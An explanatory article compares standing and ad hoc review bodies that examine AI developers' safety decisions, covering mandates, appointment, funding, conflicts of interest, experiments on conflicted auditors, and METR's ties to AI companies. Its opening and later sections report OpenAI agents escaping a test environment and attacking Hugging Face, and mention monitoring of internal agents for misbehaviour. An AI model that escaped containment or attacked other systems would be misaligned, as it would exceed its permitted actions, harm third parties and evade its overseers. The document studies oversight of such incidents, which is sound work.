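# Standing and ad hoc independent review bodies at AI developers

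## What a review body is, and what makes it standing or ad hoc

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models and release or use them. They make many safety decisions privately, such as whether a model is ready for release or how closely to monitor the AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside the company. Some developers submit some of these decisions, or mishaps that have occurred, to a review body, a group of people who examine them and report on them. A review body is standing if it is permanent, like a committee of the board of directors or a panel of outside experts, and ad hoc if it forms after a single event and disbands once it has reported.

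The need for a review body is clearest after a serious incident, when somebody has to establish what happened. In AI, the company that had the incident usually chooses the investigator. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The fullest accounts appeared on the same day in August, one of 37 pages by OpenAI and one of 91 pages by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research organisations (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had invited the outside researchers and, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, dictated the terms of their work. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that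 as far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident except at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent.

Developers ordinarily control the terms of outside review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that developers hold the data, logs and model access that any outside examination needs, so they largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. Outsiders become involved when the developer opts in to a review, or when it commissions and pays them.

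### What counts as a review body

A review body is a group with a mandate to examine a developer's safety decisions or incidents and report on them. Its findings may or may not bind the developer. The mandate is the written statement of what the body may examine, what access it has, and what it may decide or publish. Four other kinds of group do work that looks similar.

An internal safety team builds and tests safeguards and takes part in the developer's decisions, so reviewing those decisions would mean reviewing its own work. Employees can still form a review body if they did not take the decisions it reviews. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) counts a committee of employees as one possible form of ethics board and gives the Institutional Review Committee of the AI company DeepMind as an example.

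A model evaluator measures what a system can do or how it behaves. Most outside evaluators have done this by testing versions of a model through a remote connection before release, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similarly narrow scope for the "independent verification organisation", a type of licensed assessor that several American legislatures have taken up. They argue that each finding should apply to one defined service in one defined use, and never to a developer in general. A review body examines people and their decisions, such as whether managers knew that a model could break into computer networks and released it anyway.

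An auditor comes closer to being a review body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that only independent third parties with no direct financial stake in a company audit its safety and security practices. An Illinois law will require large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. A compliance auditor checks whether the company met a given requirement, while incident reviewers start from an event and have to find out whether any requirements existed and which ones mattered. An auditor whose contract extends to investigating an incident is a review body for that purpose.

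An adviser gives an opinion when asked, but has no right to see records and no duty to report. Microsoft's AI ethics committee, AETHER, fits this description, since its stated task is to advise the company's leadership. Google's external advisory council of 2019 is a borderline case. It was called an advisory body, but it planned to publish a report on its discussions, which is just enough to meet the definition of a review body.

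*Who Can Say No?* (2026) contains a term sheet for a new independent body that would collect developers' answers to three questions and judge each answer against four requirements: a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or independently tested (or an honest admission that neither has happened). The body would judge a company's conduct and publish its reasons. The term sheet rules out its acting as a regulator, model evaluator or standards body.

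The appointing party is whoever chooses, renews and can remove a review body's members. The trigger is the event or finding that requires or permits a review, together with the rule on who declares that it has occurred. Independence is freedom from control by the company under review, and anyone can check it from the rules on appointment, pay, access and publication. Impartiality is the absence of bias in judging a matter. Independence is meant to protect impartiality but cannot guarantee it. A conflict of interest is a tie or stake, such as shares in the company, that creates a risk that a member's judgement will serve something other than the review. Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a matter because of a conflict of interest.

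An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who temporarily works inside a developer with access to internal systems, records or staff. Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block what a reviewer publishes, which is much broader than a right to redact agreed categories of secrets. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact and leave editorial control with the evaluator, so that the developer cannot suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

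### Six features that separate the forms

A standing body exists continuously, with its members and powers in place before any particular matter arises. An ad hoc body forms after a matter has arisen, reviews only that matter, and dissolves after it reports. Each definition combines several facts that are easier to consider separately: when the members are chosen, when the powers are set, how long the body lasts, how many matters it hears, who starts a review, and who pays between reviews.

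The date of appointment matters because it determines what the company knows when it chooses its reviewers. A company that appoints them after an incident can look for people who understand that type of failure, but it can just as easily look for people who are likely to be gentle. If it appoints them beforehand, it cannot match them to the incident. A mandate written before an incident also reflects what the company thought reasonable when it had nothing particular to lose, while a later one is negotiated when the company already knows, or fears, what the reviewers will find. Charnock and colleagues expect that settling access in advance, and letting evaluators get to know the developer's systems, would shorten the analysis after an incident.

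Review bodies that last longer usually hear more matters, though a panel could spend two years on one accident or hear a dozen small cases in a month. If a body continues after issuing a report, it can check whether the company followed its recommendations. Hearing many matters gives a body experience and lets it notice when a new incident has the same cause as an earlier one. Its members also have more reason to stay on good terms with the company, because they expect to deal with it again.

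A review can start because the company asks for it, the body's members open it themselves, or a rule requires it. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy had a rule that at least required notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes wording under which executives who decided to proceed with a deployment would share that decision with the board of directors and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. Where no such rule exists and the members must wait for an invitation, even a permanent body of experts can be left with nothing to review.

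Only standing bodies can be paid between reviews, and whoever pays them can stop. The amounts vary widely. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, had an annual budget of $20 million when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Axon, which makes equipment for police forces, paid each member of its first ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended.

A pure standing body and a pure ad hoc body differ on most of the six points, but a body can resemble one type on some points and the other type on the rest. A pre-constituted panel, for example, has its rules and some or all of its members in place in advance but meets only when a trigger occurs. A developer might name five outside reviewers, write down what they may see and publish, and convene them only if one of its models causes serious harm. The group's membership and powers resemble those of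 a standing body, but it is more like an ad hoc body in that it works only when called and costs little in between. The appointing party might name everyone beforehand, or name a chair and a list of candidates from whom the chair picks once the facts are known. Such a panel depends on its trigger more than any other body does, since without one it never meets.

"Ad hoc" can mislead here because writers also apply it to meetings and to timing. Schuett and colleagues use it for the unscheduled meetings of a permanent board, but a board that holds such meetings is still a standing body. Charnock and colleagues call an assessment ad hoc when it takes place at the developer's discretion.

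### Eight bodies compared

The entries below for Meta, DeepMind, Google and Axon follow Schuett and colleagues and cover those bodies up to early 2023. The entry for METR's work at Anthropic follows Charnock and colleagues. The entry for the Hugging Face review is based on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The entry for the work at OpenAI by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is based on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. The entry for the consulting firm Accenture is based on Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, with the intended duration from Charnock and colleagues.

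| Body | Members chosen | Powers fixed | Duration | Matters | Who starts a review | Who pays between reviews | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | In advance, for renewable three-year terms | In advance, in bylaws | Open-ended | Many | The board, which selects its cases | Meta, through a trust funded years ahead | Standing |
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | From staff; date not described | In advance: oversight of the human rights policy | As long as the company wishes | Several, including the release of the AlphaFold model | Not described | DeepMind, as employer | Standing |
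| Google's external advisory council | In advance, by Google | In advance, advisory only | Open-ended in plan, one week in fact | Several planned | The calendar: four meetings a year planned | Not described | Standing |
| Axon's first ethics board | In advance, by Axon's directors | In advance, not binding | Three years | Several | The calendar: two meetings a year, with contact in between | Axon | Standing |
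| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | For the engagement | For the engagement | Three weeks | One: monitoring of internal agents | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | No one | Embedded, single task |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026 | After the incident | After the incident | Six days on site | One | OpenAI, by invitation | No one | Ad hoc |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | For the term | By agreement, before work began | Four months | Four claims, two reports | OpenAI and Apollo, by agreement | Not described | Embedded, fixed term |
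| Accenture at Anthropic | In advance, by Anthropic | Partly unsettled | Ongoing in plan | Many in plan | Not described | Anthropic | Embedded, nearest to standing |

Meta's board is a standing body by all six features, and the Hugging Face review is ad hoc by all six. Most of the others are mixed or incomplete. Anthropic had chosen Accenture and agreed to fund it while acknowledging that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, although the usual advice is to write the mandate before hiring the reviewer.

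The last four entries also show that "embedded" describes an assessor's access, without specifying when or for how long the assessor works. Charnock and colleagues count METR's three weeks at Anthropic and its six days at OpenAI as the same kind of exercise because in both cases outsiders worked with internal material. Yet the Anthropic exercise was a trial not prompted by any incident, while the OpenAI exercise was an investigation of an attack. An embedded assessor can therefore work under a standing, fixed-term or ad hoc arrangement.

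None of the eight is a panel set up in advance. The nearest thing to one is a proposal by Charnock and colleagues to agree terms beforehand and open a targeted investigation whenever a serious incident occurs.

### Two hard cases

A permanent committee of the board of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a standing body. If it hired a new law firm for every matter, each firm would be ad hoc, because it would be hired after the event, under a new letter of engagement, to handle only that matter. Schuett and colleagues list law firms among the outside experts that an ethics board might engage.

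When a standing committee hires a law firm to investigate, whichever of them makes the findings is the review body. If the lawyers collect documents and the committee weighs them and issues the conclusions in its own name, the committee is the review body and the lawyers are its staff. If the committee only passes on the firm's conclusions, the firm is an ad hoc review body for that matter and the committee is its appointing party. The investigators were then chosen by someone who already knew the facts of the case, so the protection of early appointment is lost. This is still somewhat better than letting management hire the lawyers, provided the committee is independent of management. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the company may already use the same outside experts, in which case their second opinion is worth little.

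METR is hard to classify because it is a permanent organisation, but it lacked the powers of a standing body. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It has its own staff and does not take payment for assessments, though it accepts free use of the models and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of such credits on the Hugging Face work. METR had no powers over OpenAI until OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation would cover. The first visit was to last two days, and two further invitations added four more.

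Each engagement is better classified as standing or ad hoc separately, because the same organisation can work in several capacities. METR was a trial assessor at Anthropic in March 2026 and an ad hoc investigator at OpenAI that summer. In November it became one of four organisations with agreements to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is to examine alignment and monitoring there. METR's permanence brings some of the benefits of a standing body, such as experienced staff and policies that predate the case, but not a right of entry. Repeated invitations from the same few companies also give METR a continuing relationship to maintain, which a panel of strangers assembled once would not have.

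### The five design choices of Schuett, Reuel and Carlier

The 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier is the first systematic treatment of how to build such a body at an AI company. The most important earlier work, in their view, was an Accenture white paper that covered only a handful of design questions. They define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which is broader than a review body because it includes boards that only advise. They are interested in whether a board can reduce large-scale harm from accidents and misuse, and they divide its design into five choices.

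The company must decide on the board's responsibilities. The paper suggests six: advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. It emphasizes oversight of releases most, because the decision to release is among the most important points at which anyone can intervene. If the board supports risk assessments, other teams may do their own checks less thoroughly because they assume the board will catch what they miss.

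The main choice in legal structure is whether the board sits inside or outside the company. An external board is a separate legal entity, and the company can bind itself to it by contract. This makes the board more independent and the company's promise more credible, which is why Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to it. An internal board learns more because its members know the people and the culture, but the company can dissolve it at will, and members who argue against a profitable plan have little protection. Either kind may set up permanent committees for recurring work or temporary ones for a single issue, so a standing body can have an ad hoc part.

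The paper's advice on membership is most specific about how members join and leave. The company can appoint the first members directly, as Axon did, or through a special formation committee, as Meta did. Letting the board choose its later members keeps the company from steering it over time. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and the member's substantive decisions should never count as such a reason. Size affects impartiality because a single conflict of interest matters more on a smaller board. Most of the boards in the paper have between ten and twenty members.

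The paper's chapter on decisions covers majorities, quorums, the calling of meetings and binding force. A quorum that is too high can leave a board unable to decide anything. Even a board with binding powers cannot make a company obey, and the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. Meta's was the only ethics board in the paper's survey that could make binding decisions. The rest had to rely on softer pressure, such as publishing their views or resigning.

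A review body's resources are money, information and outside expertise. Direct funding gives the company leverage over the body, so the paper favors an indirect route, such as a trust that holds several years' money. Problems with information are harder to fix, because a company may withhold material, deliver it late or bury it in long documents, sometimes unintentionally. The paper suggests combining sources and cross-checking them, but part-time members may not have time for this.

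Schuett, Reuel and Carlier regard an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates the work of other parts of the company. They think most of its value comes from its members.

### Timing and triggers

The framework does not include investigating incidents among its six responsibilities, although it describes the list as incomplete. It also assumes that the board already exists. It discusses who should appoint the first members, but not whether they should be appointed before or after an accident, or how that timing changes the answers to all the other questions about the board.

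The paper comes closest to explaining what should trigger a review when it discusses board meetings. A board may meet on a schedule, on demand, or on "a catalog of special occasions", for which the paper's example is the coming deployment of a new model. A deployment is an easy trigger because the company plans it and knows its date. An accident is unplanned, people may disagree about whether it was serious, and the company may be the only party that knows it occurred. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board which can meet only at fixed times, or only when the company asks, could not respond properly to an emergency. They do not say who should declare the emergency, how soon members should get access to records, or what happens if the company denies that there is anything to review.

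Having members in place does not guarantee that a review body will be consulted. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, which had existed for three years. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which was almost the only response available to them.

In later work, Charnock, Reuel and colleagues distinguish how long an assessment lasts (a fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously) from when it takes place (at the developer's discretion, periodically, after an event, or unannounced at the evaluator's discretion). They favour continuous assessment. Arnold and Llerena propose that a federal agency investigate AI incidents, but only in response to clear triggers.

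According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. If the company alone keeps the log, it also decides which incidents are the worst, even if the investigators are independent.

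## Independence, impartiality and conflicts of interest

Written rules can establish a reviewer's independence, but impartiality depends on the reviewer's judgement, and bias leaves no written record. Outsiders can only infer bias from a pattern of findings, and most AI developers have had too few outside reviews to show one. Disputes about a reviewer's fairness therefore tend to become disputes about the reviewer's ties.

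The same reviewer can be more independent in one engagement than in another. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto that team's findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Five days later, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had taken on that review under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. METR was much less independent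 in the older engagement, although nothing suggests that its staff weighed the evidence less fairly.

An earlier METR review comes close to impartiality without full independence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR worked partly from non-public material that Anthropic had shared, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its case. METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of this review, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. The review shows that a reviewer who relies on a company for information can still publish a finding that the company's argument is inadequately supported. It does not prove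 that METR was impartial, because a reviewer can find one fault and still be too gentle about the rest.

A reviewer can be independent of a developer without being impartial, and a rival developer is the clearest example. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that AI developers in the United States and China could review each other's models. If an agreement guaranteed access and publication, a Chinese developer reviewing OpenAI would be independent in every respect, because OpenAI would not appoint it, pay it or edit its report. But the reviewer would still have a conflict of interest, because it would gain customers if OpenAI looked dangerous.

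### Kinds of conflict

Pay creates a conflict of interest when the reviewer could not easily do without it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many AI assessors are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess. They cite Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture also has other business with the company it evaluates, Anthropic, whose tools it promotes to businesses. Pay puts more pressure on a standing body, which has future payments to lose. An ad hoc reviewer can settle a fixed fee in advance and collect it whatever the report contains.

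Reviewers who hope for renewal think about the next contract while writing the current report. Members of a standing body with renewable terms face this pressure directly, and a single long, non-renewable term would remove most of it. Ad hoc reviewers have no term to renew, but a firm that wants work from other developers knows that those developers will read its report before hiring it. This pressure is weaker than the pressure on a standing body, but harder to remove by rule.

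Depending on a developer for access can bias even an unpaid reviewer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. An evaluator in SecureBio's position has an obvious reason to avoid giving offence, because the company decides how much time it gets with the next model, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI was punishing SecureBio. This conflict is strongest for outside organisations that work repeatedly with the same few developers and have no right to access. It barely affects a standing committee with a guaranteed right to records, and it affects an ad hoc panel only until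 the panel reports.

A reviewer who owns shares in the company under review loses money if the findings lower its value. Koivula and Tlaie think this conflict is likely among AI assessors because some of them come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for some time. Former employees may also be judging old colleagues, or hold a grudge against them. Both problems are harder for ad hoc bodies to avoid. A standing body can give new members months to sell their shares, or replace anyone who refuses, while a panel that has to start within days must choose from the specialists who are free. Anthropic's published criteria for its evaluators exclude anyone who holds equity in the company.

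The hope of a later job at the company can influence an individual reviewer in the same way that the hope of renewal can influence a review body. Koivula and Tlaie compare assessors who take jobs at companies they have assessed to regulators who move to firms they once oversaw. Ad hoc reviewers are more exposed to this pressure because their work ends soon and they then need other work. A standing body can also require its members to wait a year or two before joining the company, which is easier to enforce when they accepted the rule on appointment, long before any incident.

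Social ties affect what reviewers find believable and what they are willing to write. An explanation from a friend sounds more reasonable than the same explanation from a stranger. Years of meetings create such ties, so in most fields they affect standing bodies more than ad hoc ones. The difference is smaller in AI, because ad hoc reviewers often have ties before the review begins. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on outside verification, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, added that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

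Reviewing one's own earlier advice is mainly a problem for standing bodies. A committee that approved a safeguard in March has to admit its own mistake if it finds in June that the safeguard was never adequate. A strictly ad hoc body has no earlier advice to review, unless one of its members previously consulted for the company. METR has a mild form of this conflict with much of the industry. It says it prototyped a way for developers to scale up their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. When METR reviews how well such a policy works, it is partly reviewing its own design.

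Reviewers with no connection to the company may still be biased by their existing views about AI risk. A reviewer who has argued for years that advanced AI will probably escape human control may read an ambiguous incident as confirmation, while one who considers such fears absurd may read it as a software bug. Everyone competent to review an AI incident has opinions about AI, so excluding people with opinions would leave nobody. The problem is worse for ad hoc bodies, because the appointing party knows what the incident looks like and can choose people whose published views suggest how they will interpret it. On a standing body, these opinions do less harm if members disagree with each other, but if the membership is one-sided, its bias will affect every matter the body hears.

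### Capture and selection

The usual argument against standing bodies is that long service leads to capture, meaning that a reviewer gradually comes to serve the interests of the company under review. The argument assumes that years of dealing with the same managers give the reviewer something to lose by being harsh, such as a renewed term, early access to models or a friendship. Whether they do depends on the rules. For example, a member who serves a single fixed term and draws pay from a trust will not lose income over a harsh report, though they may lose friends.

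The argument also applies only where the evidence leaves room for judgement, since a reviewer can hardly slant a finding that a computer log settles. AI incidents leave plenty of room, because investigators may agree on which commands an agent ran and still disagree on whether its managers should have expected them. Finally, the argument assumes that people with something to lose tend to resolve doubtful points in their own favour, often without noticing. If all of this holds, a standing body will become more lenient over time.

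A standing body may become more reluctant to criticise over time, but the experience it gains may also make it better at finding problems. The capture argument alone is not enough to establish which effect is larger.

The argument against ad hoc bodies is that a company appoints them after an incident, so it can choose reviewers to suit that incident. This requires that managers choose the reviewers themselves, want a mild report, and can tell lenient reviewers from strict ones. Managers can tell them apart because professional investigators have published reports, some sterner than others. The problem can arise even if the reviewers have not served for long. An honest reviewer can still favor the company, because managers can pick someone who sincerely believes that such failures are minor.

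The weakest premise is that the company wants a mild report. A company under public suspicion may prefer a strict reviewer whom people will believe, and OpenAI did invite two outside organisations to examine the Hugging Face attack. There are also few reviewers, which limits any company's ability to seek out a lenient one. Still, a company chooses a strict reviewer when it expects to come through the review without serious damage, so it has the most reason to look for someone else in the incidents where it most needs a strict one.

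Naming the panel in advance only partly answers the selection argument, because the company can still appoint people who are lenient in general. Having someone outside the company appoint the panel answers it more fully. This also weakens the capture argument, because a company that cannot reappoint or dismiss its reviewers has fewer ways to reward them.

### Experiments on conflicted reviewers

The best evidence on what happens when a reviewed party chooses its reviewer comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, that changed this arrangement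 for a random half of 473 plants.

The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work, whereas plants in the ordinary market reported paying around 24,000. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

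The ordinary system produced unreliable reports. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors in the control group reported only 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean, but repeat measurements placed only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

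Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once. Reporting of pollution levels also improved when researchers compared the same firm's work under the two systems, so the improvement was not simply due to differences in honesty between firms. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

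Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. Higher fees without repeat measurements would leave room for bribes, and random assignment at the old price would leave auditors unable to afford the sampling. The study also tests a psychological claim that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Whether or not that claim is right, changing the incentives eliminated most of the false reports.

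The Gujarat rules bear on the capture argument because, on paper, they already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and false reporting was still widespread. The experiment did not compare plants with and without this limit, so rotation may have done some good. But the limit clearly was not enough where plants chose their own auditors, because an auditor that lost one client to rotation could win others by being known as lenient. The selection argument therefore applied even though engagements were short.

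The finding about appointment and pay applies to AI better than the rest. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which a common fund would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Random assignment is harder because the few dozen AI evaluators in the world specialise in different things, whereas the 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat experiment were all certified for the same task. Repeat measurement is harder still, because a second team can sample the same chimney a week later but cannot measure whether a company's managers acted reasonably. It could, though, reread a random sample of the transcripts that the first team classified. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, which gave plants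 a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate, but few AI reviews are backed by a comparable sanction.

Gujarat's auditors could hope for more business, so their behaviour does not show whether a single engagement is enough to bias a reviewer. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files and score each offender with standard risk assessment instruments. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was wider on the instrument that left more to judgement. Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the difference cannot have come from lawyers choosing experts who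 already agreed with them.

This weakens the case that ad hoc reviewers are safe from bias because they have no history with the company. Being hired by a party with an interest in the answer seems to be enough to sway some professionals' judgment. A court, however, usually hears an expert from each side, and the experts may see themselves as members of a team. An incident reviewer whose mandate is to find out what happened may feel less loyalty to the client. But no opposing expert will correct the reviewer's errors unless someone other than the company commissions a second review.

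AI evaluators have so far relied heavily on disclosing conflicts of interest, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) casts doubt on this approach. In its experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, and advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high, and some of the second group had to disclose their conflict of interest. Disclosure made these advisers exaggerate more. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure.

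Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning, or they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect the warning to cause. Neither explanation carries over easily to a published safety review. The advisers in the experiment had no professional reputation at stake and nobody could check their reasoning, whereas other researchers can examine a review's methods and complain if they are poor. Readers would still have trouble deciding how much to discount a review, though. Someone who learns that a reviewer shares an office with the company's staff has no way of knowing whether to trust the review a little less or not at all.

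### METR's funding and ties

METR is the most instructive case because it has removed the most obvious conflict of interest but still has several others. It is funded mostly by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI developers. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Business Standard reports that METR secured about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026.

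Not every evaluator thinks refusing fees is the right model. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that developers' evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they would be in an established industry. Fees make an evaluator dependent on its clients, but an evaluator that refuses them has to depend on donors. METR needs large donations to pay its staff. Its founder, Barnes, explains that it has to compete with AI companies for talent, and its job postings have offered salaries of up to $503,000.

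METR disclosed, in a report that NPR quotes, that its free use of AI companies' models and its work with non-public ones incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and treats the free use as payment. AI companies sell their models by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, so millions of dollars' worth of free tokens is a gift of their main product. The objection applies most to the tokens METR uses for its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to buy or do without. It applies less to tokens used for testing, because a company has to let an evaluator run the model under test, and charging for that would only make scrutiny more expensive.

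METR's personal ties to AI companies are closer than its financial ones. It has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, its team includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that the investigator was reviewing a spouse's organisation, but leaves open when discussions about the appointment began.

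Gyges argues that METR could not meet the standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, Gyges says, METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves from reviewing Anthropic. METR replies that it has adopted a conflict of interest policy, which according to NPR balances "required skills and potential bias". It commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Cain and colleagues' result is a reason to care more about reducing conflicts than disclosing them. METR has a fair case for hiring former AI company staff, because few other people understand how these systems work. That scarcity is a weaker reason for sharing offices with current staff, since METR could rent elsewhere without losing expertise.

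Critics have also examined who funds METR's donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, was called Open Philanthropy when it funded the research centre from which METR emerged. Gyges notes that Coefficient Giving's main backers are investors in Anthropic and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. To Gyges, METR seems to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that he cannot prove it.

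The writer Kevin Bass made a broader version of this charge, which Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats without verifying it. Bass claims that METR ultimately relies on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who put an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. METR's incomplete list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation.

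This chain of money could soften a review only if METR's staff believed that criticising Anthropic might lose them donations. That is possible, but many of these donors fund AI safety because they think AI is dangerous, and a lenient review might annoy them more than a critical one. The funding seems more likely to favour people who already take catastrophic risk seriously. Several of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Curi reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to both the movement and the companies.

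David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned whether METR was fully independent, citing its links to Anthropic's staff and investors, according to Infobae. Other critics accuse METR and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt competitors and open-source projects. Infobae adds that there is no evidence of METR acting on Anthropic's instructions or of a coordinated plan. Being too close to Anthropic would make METR too lenient with that company, while a commitment to a pessimistic view of AI would make it too harsh on every developer. If METR had both biases, they would distort its judgment most when it compared Anthropic with a competitor that takes these risks less seriously. METR's finding against Anthropic's February report is evidence against simple favouritism, but it is little evidence of whether the two share an outlook, because people who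 agree that a risk is serious can still disagree about whether a document has dealt with it.

Gyges's remaining objections concern METR's size and powers. METR had about 35 employees when it spoke to the press, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Six METR employees, or about a sixth of a staff that size, now have hardware, office space and internal access at Anthropic. They can examine selected questions in depth but cannot watch the whole company. In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited anything and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight.

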